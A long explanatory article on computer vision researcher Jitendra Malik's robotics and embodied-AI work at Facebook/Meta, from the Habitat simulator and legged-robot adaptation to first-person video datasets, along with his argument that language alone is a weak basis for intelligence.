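# Jitendra Malik at Meta's AI research lab: robotics, embodied AI and doubts about language-only models

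## Malik's move from Berkeley to Facebook in 2018

Jitendra Malik is a computer vision researcher who has taught at the University of California, Berkeley since 1986. In 2018 he joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the fundamental research lab of the company now called Meta, to lead its site in Menlo Park, California. There he helped build a simulator of home interiors for training robots, co-led the collection of a large set of first-person videos, and worked on robots that walk and handle objects. He also argued that language alone is a poor basis for intelligence, while Meta was increasingly focusing on language models. He has since left Meta, and by February 2026, when he gave the seminar *Robot Learning, With Inspiration From Child Development* at Carnegie Mellon University, he was a vice president and distinguished scientist at Amazon and still held his chair at Berkeley.

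Most of Malik's work at Facebook was in embodied AI, the study of agents that perceive and act through a real or simulated body. His doubts about language-only models concern grounding, the connection between words and the things, perceptions and actions they refer to. For example, a program trained only on text can learn that people sit on chairs but might not be able to find one in an unfamiliar room.

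### FAIR in 2018

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and later a Turing Award winner, joined Facebook in December 2013 as FAIR's founding director, according to Fortune (2025). Five years later, the lab was still small for a company of Facebook's size. Vanian (2018), in *Facebook’s Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs*, put it at about 170 people. They worked in Menlo Park, New York, Paris, Montreal and Tel Aviv, and the lab added Seattle, Pittsburgh and London that year.

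FAIR resembled a university department in many ways. When Facebook (2018) announced Malik's hiring on July 17, LeCun wrote that the lab's researchers "have the freedom to control their own agenda". They published early and gave away much of their code. In a December post on the lab's first five years, Facebook listed results including PyTorch, a neural-network toolkit that many researchers outside the company had adopted, and Detectron, a library for finding objects in images.

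The resemblance extended to the staff, many of whom were professors. LeCun kept a post at New York University, Joelle Pineau at McGill, and Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra at Georgia Tech. Researchers with these joint appointments split their week between the company and the university and continued to supervise doctoral students. The arrangement gave professors engineers and computing power that a university could rarely offer, and it let Facebook hire people who would not have left academia outright and get to know students it might hire next. Facebook also paid millions of dollars to the schools it had recruited from.

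Some researchers objected to this kind of arrangement. In May 2018 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, told GeekWire that he believed Facebook's original offers to language researchers at the University of Washington would have taken 80 percent of their time. Dan Weld, a professor there, spoke of companies "eating the seed corn". LeCun replied that Facebook put its labs near universities so that professors could keep doing substantial research and teaching there. That answers the charge that Facebook was emptying departments, but not Etzioni's complaint about how professors' time was divided, because a professor who is on campus one day a week still has a joint appointment. Facebook did not publish how Malik would divide his time, saying only that he would keep a part-time affiliation with Berkeley to advise students.

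A year later Malik, who held posts at both Berkeley and Facebook, helped set up a formal version of the arrangement and announced it. Facebook AI (2019) described a new program at Berkeley's AI lab, of which Malik was a founding director, with Facebook, Amazon, Google, Samsung and Wave Computing as partners. Facebook and Berkeley planned up to eight joint projects a year for five years. Each project would involve a Berkeley student, a Berkeley professor and a Facebook researcher, a grouping Malik called a triangle. The partners expected to make all of the work public, including the code. But a committee of Facebook scientists was to identify the projects, so the choice of topics was less open than the results.

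### What his post was

Facebook wrote that Malik had "recently joined from UC Berkeley to lead FAIR out of Menlo Park", which is easy to misread as putting him in charge of the whole lab. MediaPost's *Facebook Makes AI Hires, Investment* placed him in Menlo Park but said the company had poached him "to lead FAIR", which can be misread the same way.

Jérôme Pesenti, who had helped develop IBM's Watson system, already had that job. SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook* (2018) reported that he took over FAIR and Facebook's applied machine learning group in January 2018, while LeCun became chief AI scientist. Malik ran the lab at company headquarters, as VentureBeat described the appointment at the time. His later titles fit this reading. Facebook called him a research director in 2019, and the Infosys Prize's *Prof. Jitendra Malik* lists him as director of research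 at FAIR in Menlo Park. Facebook had described Berkeley as his part-time job in 2018, but in the biography for a University of Washington lecture, Malik (2024) was a "(part-time) Research Scientist Director" at Meta.

Malik did not come to run a robotics lab either. The lab meant chiefly for robotics was the new one in Pittsburgh, which Facebook announced on the same day. Its leader was Jessica Hodgins, a Carnegie Mellon professor and former head of research at Disney's Pittsburgh lab, who studied human motion and how to reproduce it in animated figures and machines. Her Carnegie Mellon colleague Abhinav Gupta, who had used robot arms to learn grasping by trial, joined her. Spice (2018) explained in *Hodgins, Gupta Join Facebook AI Research* that both stayed on at the university part-time. They also planned to work on reasoning, AI as an aid to creative work, and machines that learn continuously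 over years. In its paragraph about Malik, Facebook praised him as a vision researcher and did not mention robots. Still, LeCun told reporters that robotics work was under way at several sites, and he named Menlo Park first.

### Why a social media company wanted robots

Before taking the job at Facebook in 2013, LeCun asked Mark Zuckerberg which areas of AI to stay out of, and Zuckerberg said he could see no good reason to work on robotics. Vanian (2021) reported in *Why robots may need skin* that LeCun told this story at a briefing and added that the company later found it needed robotics to make progress in AI generally.

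In 2018 he gave several reasons. One was that many of the best AI researchers wanted to work on robots, and a lab that ignored the subject would lose them. Another was that robots were going to spread through workplaces and homes, and Facebook ought to have the expertise when they did. The company already used some robots in its data centers.

The scientific reason concerned how much practice machines need. Image recognition systems then learned from millions of labeled pictures, and game-playing programs from huge numbers of trial games. A robot cannot practice on that scale because each attempt takes time and wears out parts. "Clearly we're missing something in terms of how humans can learn so fast," LeCun said in AP's *Why is Facebook keen on robots*, and he thought the best ideas so far had come from robotics. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist whom AP also interviewed, valued the field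 as a reality check because the physical world keeps producing rare events that no one planned for. In a May 2019 post about its robots, among them six-legged walkers and hands with touch sensors, Facebook AI (2019) similarly argued that noisy data and experiments that can't be sped up are useful tests for learning methods.

These reasons are not equally strong. The recruitment argument holds only as long as the people a company most wants to hire care about robots. The forecast was not tied to a product, and Vanian wrote in 2018 that Facebook hoped to apply the results to its business "in unspecified ways". The scientific argument is the strongest and also the closest to Malik's own interests, but it relies on a company paying for research that may benefit it in another area, or much later.

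### From recognizing objects to moving among them

Malik was best known for his work in computer vision. He and Jianbo Shi developed normalized cuts, a method of segmentation, or dividing an image into regions that correspond to objects. It treats the pixels as a network, with stronger links between similar ones, and cuts the network where the links are weak relative to the groups they join. His group later produced R-CNN, which proposes candidate regions in a picture and uses a neural network to classify each one, so that it locates objects as well as identifying them. FAIR researchers had built on R-CNN to develop Mask R-CNN, which won a best paper award in 2017 and which Facebook was using in products.

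By then Malik had begun to ask what vision is for. On the page for his Berkeley course, *CS 294-277, Robots That Learn*, Malik (2026) says his goal is machines that match humans and other animals at motor control, which he defines as "connecting perception to action in the physical world". Researchers at Berkeley and Google made an early attempt at this before he went to Facebook. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (Gupta, Tolani and colleagues, 2017), with Malik as the last author, describes a neural network trained to find its way through buildings it had never visited.

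The classical approach has two separate stages. The robot first builds a geometric map from laser, depth or camera measurements while tracking its own position, and then a planning program searches the map for a path. The map contains only what the sensors have already observed. A person looking for a room at the far end of an office building heads for the hallway rather than the conference room, because hallways usually lead somewhere. The classical robot has no such expectations and can only explore. The system is also brittle, since a blank corridor wall may cause the mapping stage, and with it the whole system, to fail even if the robot only had to keep going straight.

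At the other extreme, some researchers had trained networks end to end, with a single learning process covering everything from the camera's pixels to the choice of action. The simplest of these networks react only to the current view and have no memory, so they cannot plan a detour. Gupta and colleagues kept the map and the planner but made both trainable parts of one network.

At each step the network turns the camera image into an estimate of the space around the robot as seen from above, along with a confidence for each part of the estimate. It shifts its previous map to allow for the robot's movement and then takes a weighted average:

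new map = (old confidence × old map + current confidence × current estimate) ÷ (old confidence + current confidence)

The two confidences are added to form the weight for the next step. The planner then gives every location a value and repeatedly updates it to the highest sum of a neighboring location's value and the reward for moving there. This continues until information about the goal has spread across the map and the robot can follow the rising values. To save computation, the planner starts on a coarse version of the map and refines the plan on finer ones.

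During training, a program computed the shortest route to the goal and supplied the correct next move from wherever the robot was, including places it had reached by mistake. The researchers didn't give the network correct maps to learn from. Its mapping part learned to store whatever helped the planner choose good moves, including some information beyond geometry. A simple readout trained on the stored map could predict the open floor behind a doorway reasonably well and distinguish a hallway from a room.

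The same kind of knowledge helps in a home. In Malik's later version of the problem, a robot enters a newly rented Airbnb and has to find a television or a potted plant. If it has learned how homes are usually laid out, it can try the living room before the bathroom, even though it has seen neither. The 2017 experiments used scans of three office and teaching buildings rather than homes, two for training and one for testing.

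The results depended heavily on the sensor. The table shows scores on a measure called SPL, in which a failed trip scores zero and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. A score of 100 percent would mean that every trip succeeded by the shortest route.

| Method | Color images only | Depth images |
|---|---|---|
| Classical map, then plan | 15.9% | 80.6% |
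| Learned network | 59.6% | 73.1% |
| Learned network, six more training buildings | 70.8% | 82.3% |

With color images alone, the classical method detected obstacles that were not there and failed to reconstruct plain walls, which the robot then bumped into. With depth images, which supply the geometry directly, it beat the learned network until the network had more buildings to train on. Both methods also received the robot's exact position at every step, which no real robot has, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that more tuning might have improved the classical system. The experiment therefore shows that learned expectations help a great deal when measurements are poor, but it does not show that learning replaces maps.

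In a second task, the robot had to reach any chair, door or table. The network received a code for the category, not a sentence, and had to connect it to what such objects look like and where they tend to be, which is a very limited form of grounding. With color images it succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the classical system. With the six extra buildings, its success rate rose to 54 percent.

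The researchers then ran the network on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot with a color camera and a laptop. Training a controller in simulation and then running it on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer. In *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized*, Google robotics researcher evjang (2021) writes that training in simulation improves reproducibility, reduces safety concerns during learning, and avoids the need to maintain thousands of robots that wear out at different rates. However, the controller may learn behavior that works in the simulator but fails outside it. The TurtleBot made five runs on each of ten routes, none of which allowed a straight path to the goal. In 34 of the 50 runs, it ended close to the target without touching anything. In ten of the failures it hit or grazed something or tripped over rods on the floor, and in the other six it never got around an obstacle.

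The 68 percent success rate was encouraging for a network trained only on scans of quite different buildings, with no adjustment for the real world, though it would be far too low for a household robot. The gains from adding just six buildings suggested that the next step was to train on many more interiors. Habitat, the simulator that Malik helped create at Facebook, made that practical.

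## Simulated homes, first-person video and robots that learn, 2019 to 2025

Habitat appeared in April 2019, nine months after Facebook announced Malik's hiring. The program loads 3D scans of real buildings and draws what a robot's camera would see from any point inside them. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) reported in *Habitat* that it drew more than 10,000 images a second on one graphics processor. That speed made months of simulated practice feasible, whereas most earlier simulators of building interiors managed tens or hundreds of images a second.

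Malik is listed tenth of the paper's twelve authors, and Dhruv Batra, the senior researcher, is listed last. Most of the team worked at Facebook, with others at Georgia Tech, Simon Fraser University and Intel.

### Scoring a trip

Habitat's experiments relied on SPL, the path-efficiency score in the results for Malik's 2017 network. Malik had helped to define it the year before Habitat appeared. By 2018 research groups were testing navigation in so many incompatible ways that their results were hard to compare. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, set out the recommendations of an eleven-member working group that included Malik. The main one was to make SPL, short for success weighted by path length, the primary measure:

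SPL = (1/N) Σ S·l / max(p, l)

N is the number of trips, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route taken. A robot that travels 12.5 m to a goal when the shortest route is 10 m scores 10 ÷ 12.5, or 0.8. If it fails its next trip, its average falls to 0.4. The robot also has to signal that it has arrived, so that it doesn't get credit for passing a goal, such as a refrigerator, by accident.

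An SPL of 0.5 can mean that half the trips succeeded by the shortest route, or that all of them succeeded by routes twice as long as necessary. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) criticizes the score for ignoring time, so that a robot can stop and pivot without losing points, while one that takes a faster but wider curve loses them. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls SPL a key metric, and *Mine Odyssey* (2026) uses it to score agents on 180 tasks in the video game Minecraft.

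### More practice changes the result

The main experiment in Habitat returned to the question of whether a robot should learn to navigate or should build a map and plan a route. Each agent received the coordinates of a goal in a building it had never visited. It could move forward 25 cm, turn ten degrees or stop. During training it got a reward for moving closer, a bonus for arriving and a small penalty for every step. Savva and colleagues gave the network a memory but no built-in map or planner, both of which Malik and his coauthors had included in 2017.

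Earlier comparisons had stopped at about five million steps of practice, with the classical mapping system ahead. Savva and colleagues continued to 75 million. The agent with a depth camera caught up after roughly 10 million steps in one collection of buildings and 30 million in another with larger buildings. By the end it scored 0.79 against 0.51 for the classical system in the first collection, and 0.54 against 0.39 in the second.

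That is good evidence for practice, but weaker evidence for learned vision. With color images alone, the agent scored 0.46 in the smaller buildings, hardly better than the 0.42 of an agent with no camera, which mostly followed walls. Every agent had a perfect position sensor and moved exactly as commanded. Savva and colleagues suspected that the position sensor explained why color vision added so little. They also did not claim that learning was better in general, because they had tested only one example of each approach.

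Habitat 2.0 (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) let the robot change its surroundings. It had 111 layouts of an apartment that artists had spent more than 900 hours modeling, with drawers that slide and a refrigerator that opens. Batra was again the last of the 21 authors, and Malik was 19th. The team kept the simulator fast by leaving out cloth, liquids and touch. They also simplified grasping by letting an object snap into the gripper once the gripper came within 15 cm of it.

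The first test was to pick up one object from a cluttered surface. The table gives success rates for a network trained end to end and for a classical system that mapped the obstacles and planned the arm's movement.

| Setting | Learned | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 91.7% | 70.2% |
| New room layouts | 86.3% | 72.7% |
| New objects | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| New furniture | 52.7% | 60.3% |

The learned system lost its advantage as the test conditions became less like its training. Szot and colleagues expected more furniture models to help, a plausible idea they did not test. They also found that a network with no camera, given only the goal's coordinates and the robot's joint positions, could pick up the object 78 percent of the time in new layouts. It moved the arm slowly enough that bumping into things rarely counted as a failure. A high score on this task is therefore poor evidence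 that a robot can use vision.

The single end-to-end network failed almost completely at whole chores, such as tidying a house or setting a table, and the team could not find a reward that would fix it "despite prolonged effort". Training separate skills and using a planning program to order them worked better. But errors accumulated, and one skill often made the next one harder, for example by parking the robot where its arm could not reach or by opening a drawer only partway.

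### Walking without sight

Habitat 2.0 does not calculate how wheels grip the floor, so its simulated robots glide across it. For a walking robot, contact with the ground is the main difficulty. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to adjust to new ground within a fraction of a second. Malik was more central to this project, as the last of four authors. It was a joint effort of Berkeley's AI lab and FAIR. Two of the authors were at Carnegie Mellon, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, later provided some support.

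The method has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, a walking controller receives the robot's current state, its previous action and a summary of facts that a real robot could not observe directly. There are 17 of these hidden values, covering friction, the weight and position of the load, the strength of each motor and the height of the ground. A small network compresses them into eight numbers:

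z = μ(e)

a = π(x, previous a, z)

Here e stands for the hidden facts, z for the eight-number summary, x for the robot's state and a for the joint positions it should aim for next. The controller and the compressing network learn together by trial and error. The reward increases for moving forward and decreases for wasted effort, hard footfalls and jerky motion. Training took about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

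In the second stage, another network learns to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions, using the correct z from the simulator for comparison. It can do this because a leg responds differently to the same command on ice than on carpet. Kumar and colleagues trained the network on walks guided by its own early, inaccurate estimates so that it would also learn from stumbles. On the real robot, this network updates the estimate ten times a second, while the controller acts a hundred times a second.

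They then ran the system on a 12 kg Unitree A1 with no further training. The robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing. Its training had included no stairs, but it walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70 percent of attempts. It crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80 percent of attempts and, with plastic wrapped around its feet, crossed an oily sheet nine times out of ten. It could carry a load equal to its own weight. The indoor percentages are rough because each comes from only five trials.

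The simulated tests show more clearly where the improvement came from. The full system succeeded 73.5 percent of the time, close to the 76.2 percent of a version that received the true hidden facts. Without the second network, success fell to 52.1 percent. A version that estimated friction, load and the other hidden facts directly reached only 56.5 percent. The system only had to determine how the robot should change its gait, not identify the surface, and several different surfaces may call for the same change.

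But the robot could not see, so it responded to a step only after touching it with a foot. A sudden drop, or rocks catching several legs at once, could make it fall. Kumar and colleagues concluded that a robot would need a camera to walk reliably.

### Learning from what people see

Simulation offers practice, but the scenes in Habitat contained no people cooking or repairing anything. Egocentric video, recorded by a camera that people wear as they go about their activities, offered another source of experience. Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) released 3,670 hours of it in *Ego4D*, from 931 people in nine countries. The largest earlier collection had about 100 hours, all filmed in kitchens.

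According to the paper's contribution statement, Malik's role was "scientific advising", and Kristen Grauman, of FAIR and the University of Texas at Austin, initiated and led the project. Facebook ran it with 13 universities, most of which recruited their own participants. People wore cameras for one to ten hours and mostly went about their day. The team in Hyderabad sent cameras to coordinators across India and recorded people making bricks by hand, knitting and cutting hair.

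Annotators watched each video and wrote a sentence about every action, producing 3.85 million sentences in all. Other annotations supported five groups of tasks. In one, a program must find the moment that answers a question such as "What did I put in the drawer?" In another, it must identify when an object begins to change, as when a knife starts to cut. Two concern conversation, including who is speaking and whether they are addressing the camera wearer. In the last, the program must predict what the wearer will do next. Grauman and colleagues compared this forecasting task to the training of language models, with a person's next action in place of the next word.

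The collection had gaps. Most participants lived in cities or college towns, and because of the pandemic, the videos show a lot of cooking and cleaning and few public gatherings. Short battery life skewed the recordings toward the busier parts of the day. The videos are also limited for robotics because they show where a hand goes but not how hard it presses.

### One visual model for many robots

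Researchers had already begun training robot vision on Ego4D, but each group tested its model on different tasks. In *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex?* (2023), Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues tested the models on the same 17 simulated tasks, including walking, turning a pen and finding objects in a house. Three researchers at Georgia Tech and Meta shared first authorship, and Malik was 12th of 17 authors from Meta and several universities.

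No existing model did best on all seven groups of tasks. R3M did best on three and MVP on three others, while CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, did best on the search for named objects. The team then trained its own model, VC-1, on 5.6 million images from Ego4D, other videos of people handling things, tours of houses and ordinary photographs. The model was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of each image, so no one had to supply labels. For the main tests, the researchers froze the visual model and trained only a controller on top of it.

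VC-1 had the best average, at 68.7 percent, but MVP was just behind at 67.5, and several models beat VC-1 on particular tasks. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. Adding house tours to Ego4D raised the larger network's average by 3.6 points, while adding a similar amount of footage of hands raised it by 0.9.

The comparison with CLIP bears on Malik's doubts about language. VC-1 beat CLIP on all seven groups of tasks, although CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images. But the CLIP network in the test was much smaller. A version of VC-1 of the same size, trained on the same images as the full one, won on six of the seven and lost narrowly on finding named objects, the task where captions would seem most useful. First-person video was therefore better preparation for most of these tasks, but captions were still of some use.

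Adapting VC-1 to each task helped a great deal, though no single method worked for all of them. Retraining the whole network raised the success rate from 70.3 to 81.6 percent on the task of finding the place shown in a photograph, but lowered it from 88.8 to 22.7 percent on a set of tabletop tasks with few demonstrations, probably because the network fitted those examples too closely. A better method for the tabletop tasks was to continue the image-reconstruction training on pictures from the task and then freeze the network again. On a real robot arm, this second method succeeded in 85 percent of trials, compared with 70 percent for unadapted VC-1 and 55 percent for MVP.

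Meta AI's *Robots that learn from videos of human activities and simulated interactions* (2023) presented the result more favorably than Majumdar and colleagues, who had concluded that a universal visual model did not yet exist. It said that VC-1 "matches or outperforms best-known results" on the 17 tasks. That describes the adapted versions, and even they were slightly behind the best-known results on some tasks.

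### Finding things in real homes

The same announcement described a practical use of Habitat. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech had trained a robot entirely in simulation to pick up objects and put them away. One network chose among separate skills, and another corrected them when conditions looked unfamiliar. This addressed the hand-off problem in Habitat 2.0. Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm, completed 59 of 60 runs (98 percent) in an apartment and a university lab without building a map. A conventional planning system completed 73 percent. Spot was given the approximate locations of the furniture, and Boston Dynamics' own software moved its legs and arm. Meta credited Malik for VC-1 but not for this robot.

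Malik was more closely involved in a system that kept the map. In *GOAT* (2023), Chang, Gervet and colleagues sent a Spot robot into nine rented homes to find objects from a category name, a photograph or a description such as "the potted plant next to the couch". Malik was one of six authors credited with equal contributions, at Meta, Mistral AI and four universities.

As the robot moves, Mask R-CNN picks out objects in its camera images. The system places them on a map and saves pictures of each one. When it receives a new goal, it searches those pictures, using CLIP to match descriptions and a separate program to match photographs. If it finds a match, a conventional planner computes the route. Otherwise, the robot heads for the nearest unexplored area. A language model is used only to extract the type of object from a written description.

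Over 90 hours and 675 goals, the robot succeeded 83 percent of the time. Success meant stopping within a meter of the correct object in at most 200 steps.

| System | Category | Photograph | Description | Average SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GOAT | 94.3% | 86.4% | 68.2% | 0.64 |
| Memory erased after each goal | 76.4% | 59.4% | 45.3% | 0.19 |
| No distinction between objects of one type | 94.1% | 28.6% | 27.6% | 0.40 |
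| CLIP on Wheels, an earlier system | 65.3% | 46.1% | 40.8% | 0.42 |

The 83 percent figure overstates how well the robot did in unfamiliar homes, because each run contained five to ten goals and the robot got to know the home along the way. It succeeded 60 percent of the time on the first goal, when the home was new to it, and about 90 percent of the time from the fifth goal on. Most of that improvement came from remembering where things were. GOAT explored whatever was closest, so it made little use of the expectations about home layouts that Malik had wanted robots to learn.

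Goals given as descriptions were the hardest. CLIP often missed the details that distinguish one bed or chair from another, which is a problem of grounding. Chang and colleagues also found that newer detectors, built to recognize almost any object someone might name, were less reliable than the 2017 Mask R-CNN. They suspected that images from the internet contain too little of what a robot sees in a home. Some of these problems were still on the research agenda three years later, when Yilun Du's list of what robot vision must achieve, in a section of the white paper *Visual General Intelligence* (2026), included coping with unfamiliar situations and keeping a consistent record of a scene over long periods.

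### Touch

When a robot holds an object, its fingers block the camera's view. In *Neural feels with neural fields*, Suresh, Qi and colleagues (2023) combined vision with touch to work out the shape and position of an object the robot had never handled. FAIR, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and two German institutions worked together on the project, called NeuralFeels. Sudharshan Suresh of Carnegie Mellon and FAIR was the first author, and Malik was seventh of twelve.

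The hand had four fingers, each tipped with soft gel and a tiny camera that filmed the gel as it deformed. One network turned those images into measurements of the surface being touched. Another represented the object's shape by giving the distance from any point in space to the object's surface, which is zero on the surface and negative inside. As the hand turned the object for 30 seconds, the system alternated between updating its estimates of the object's shape and position.

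In 70 experiments with 14 objects, the estimated position was off by an average of 4.7 mm. Adding touch to vision reduced the error by 21 percent in simulation and 27 percent on the real hand. The gain reached 94 percent in a simulated test with a Rubik's cube of known shape, from camera angles where the hand hid most of it. On the real hand, touch improved tracking by only 3.9 percent when a model of the object was provided and the camera had a clear view. The real fingertips were less sensitive than the simulated ones, and a person sometimes had to step in when the hand lost control of the object.

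The hand did not yet use these estimates to control its fingers. Like the walking robot, it ran on a controller trained in simulation that used only proprioception. Suresh and colleagues left controlling the hand with vision and touch to later work.

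## Malik's case against language as the foundation of AI, 2021 to 2026

In August 2021 Stanford University announced a center to study what it called foundation models, which learn from broad data and which developers can adapt to many tasks. Most of the examples were large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions or do other work. At the center's first workshop that month, Malik called these models "castles in the air".

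Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* quoted Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who also disliked the name because she thought it would cut language models off from the criticism they had already attracted. Malik objected on scientific grounds. According to a press report that Slashdot reposted, he agreed that language models had great practical use, but argued from evolutionary biology that language builds on other kinds of intelligence, such as interaction with the physical world. In October he gave his reasons in a short essay, *Response on "Foundation Models"*.

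### What he granted and what he denied

The essay begins with what Malik liked. His own group had been early to train a big general model and then fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job). Its R-CNN model learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, before it learned to locate objects. He had no objection to transformers, the network design behind LLMs, and had worked on them himself. He also thought it made sense for big technology companies, including Facebook, where he then worked, to invest in language models.

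Malik objected to the word "foundation", which he took to imply that language models could be a template for all AI research, as logic and rule-based expert systems had once seemed to be. He acknowledged that this might be a stronger claim than Stanford intended.

Malik argued instead from the embodiment hypothesis, as formulated by the cognitive scientists Linda Smith and Michael Gasser. They hold that intelligence emerges as an agent senses and acts in its environment, and that people owe their flexible intelligence to starting as babies in a physical, social and linguistic world. Malik did not think AI had to copy a baby's development in detail, but he thought a broadly capable system would need much of what that development produces: perception, action, a commonsense grasp of physics, an understanding of other minds, and language connected to all of these. In his view, language models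 lacked sensorimotor grounding, because nothing they sensed or did tied their words to the world. He therefore thought research that neglected so many components was unlikely to lead to broad intelligence.

The essay ends with advice on research strategy that does not depend on the embodiment hypothesis. After more than forty years in AI, Malik believed the field tends to over-invest in its current approach and miss the next big idea, so he wanted universities to pursue many approaches at once.

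### Does the human order bind machines?

Malik developed the evolutionary part of the argument in a lecture at Berkeley in March 2023. According to Berkeley Talks' *Jitendra Malik on the sensorimotor road to artificial intelligence* (2023), he started with the first multicellular animals that could move, which appeared about 550 million years ago. Moving let them find food in new places, but they had to perceive where to go. Hands and tools came much later, and in Malik's account language came later still. He has also argued that all human languages depend on notions of space and time, which must have come from perceiving and acting.

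This is a reasonable account of how people came to have language, but it doesn't show what a machine needs, because a language model learns from text written by people who already had bodies. The model can learn something about objects, space and cause from that text without repeating the history that produced it. Researchers need experiments to find out how much it can learn this way.

Machines have acquired some of these abilities in roughly the reverse order. Buteau reports in *Lessons from Jitendra Malik* that Malik made this point in the 2023 lecture, contrasting AI's success on exams with ordinary kitchen tasks that a young person can do and a robot can't. He credited the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had observed that a child's perception and mobility are harder to engineer than adult-level performance on some tests.

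The results of 2026 are much harder to reconcile with his essay. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The community that maintains Lean, a computer proof checker, certified it the next day. The same month, the evaluation group METR reported that public models could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, mostly in software. Malik's 2021 statement that language models had shown their power only in "narrow" settings no longer holds, and these results also refute the claim that a system must have a body before it can reason well.

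In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports LeCun's reply that mathematics and code are special because the reasoning they require is mostly symbol manipulation. That may be right, but it narrows the grounding argument to a claim about everyday physical tasks, so success in mathematics is not evidence for or against it.

Malik's forecasts have fared worse than his argument. In 2020 he expected language to be the hardest part of AI and did not expect human-level AI within 20 years. He called fears of it in the next 10 or 20 years unwarranted because they assumed unrealistically fast progress. He said people should worry about systems already in use, such as those that could make biased decisions or self-driving cars that could kill pedestrians. These forecasts concerned how capable AI would become and how soon, and his case against language models is also about capability.

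### What "foundation" meant

Bommasani and Percy Liang, who directed the Stanford center, answered on its behalf in *Reflections on Foundation Models*. They had considered names such as "base model" and "platform model" and held a tournament among the candidates. They chose "foundation" because a foundation comes first and is useless until someone builds on it. They had avoided "foundational" because it would have suggested that the models supplied the basic principles of AI, and they said they did not believe that such models alone were AI's foundation.

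Malik and Stanford barely disagreed on this point, because Malik was attacking the idea of a template for all AI, while Stanford was defending a common starting point for many applications. Malik later helped build a foundation model in Stanford's sense, the visual model VC-1.

In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis offered yet another definition, arguing that a foundation is something that works reliably enough to build on, as an operating system does for a word processor. As an example of unreliability, they cited a model that mistook an apple for an iPod because someone had attached a piece of paper reading "iPod" to it. Bommasani and Liang largely conceded this too, since they described the existing foundations as shaky.

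The more important part of Bommasani and Liang's reply concerned grounding. They quoted Malik's list of missing components, agreed that they mattered, and pointed out that a foundation model does not have to learn from text alone. CLIP had learned from pictures with captions, and MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. PIGLeT joined a language model to a neural network that predicted how objects change when something happens to them.

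That is a good answer to anyone who thinks foundation models are limited to text, but only a partial one to Malik, who had asked for sensorimotor grounding. CLIP and MERLOT connect words to what a camera records, but neither model acts and then observes the result. PIGLeT comes closer because it deals with the effects of actions. Even the link between words and images can be too unreliable for a robot, as CLIP's mistakes with written descriptions in GOAT later showed.

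Malik held that training on text alone leaves a model without sensorimotor grounding, though in the essay he called language models "quite useful". He has also come to argue that robot hands need touch and a sense of force as well as sight. This is separate from his objection to text-only training, since even a model trained on video would lack direct data on touch and force.

### From an argument to a method

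The 2023 lecture included an example of grounding in practice. Malik and his colleagues wanted to add a camera to their blind walking robot without having people label its images. When a robot stands on stairs, its joint angles show how high each foot is, so they trained the vision system to predict, from the current image, the heights that the legs would measure 1.5 seconds later. Each step supplied the correct answer for an earlier image. According to Berkeley Talks, the robot was clumsy on the first day, better on the second, and could get all the way up the stairs on the third.

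When Malik gave his talk on robot learning and child development in October 2024, he presented recent results in walking, navigation and manipulation, and said that imitating people from video "would go a long way" toward solving the shortage of robot data. By February 2026, when he gave the talk again at Carnegie Mellon, he had singled out manipulation with multi-fingered hands as one of the biggest challenges in robotics. He also had a more definite plan, in which a program would reconstruct people's hands and the objects they handle in 3D, and a robot would then practice the same movements in a physics simulator. He called the simulator a "pre-trained world model" because it already contains the laws of motion that a neural network would otherwise have to learn. He warned that the robot must also account for the forces at the point of contact, as well as copying what a person's hand looks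 like.

Martial Hebert, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about how a chatbot can't pick up a coffee mug. Picking one up involves the geometry of the scene, the movement of the hand and the contact with the mug, which he considered much more complex than predicting the next word.

Many roboticists had meanwhile chosen a different approach, the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and instructions and outputs robot actions. Developers usually build VLAs on models already trained on images and text. In a post in early June 2026, Malik advised computer vision researchers not to focus too much on VLAs.

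### Robot data from everyday video

*Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026), which Malik wrote with five Berkeley colleagues that month, closely follows the plan from his February talk. It describes a way to turn ordinary color video of people handling things into movements for a robot hand. The team did the work at Berkeley, and Amazon had no part in it.

The first half of the method reconstructs the scene. One program tracks the person's hand. Another, SAM 3D, which Malik had co-authored, estimates an object's shape and position from a single image. Run on each frame separately, it would give the object a slightly different shape every time. The researchers therefore take the shape from one frame and keep it. SAM 3D starts from random noise and refines its estimate in small steps, and at each step they blend that estimate with a reference at the same level of noise:

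new estimate = (1 − α) × SAM 3D's estimate + α × reference

The reference for the shape is the one they have already chosen, and α is at least 0.9, so the shape barely changes. The reference for the position comes from the previous frame, and α depends on how fast the object is turning. Volunteers who compared the results on 150 videos preferred this tracking to the leading alternative 67 percent of the time.

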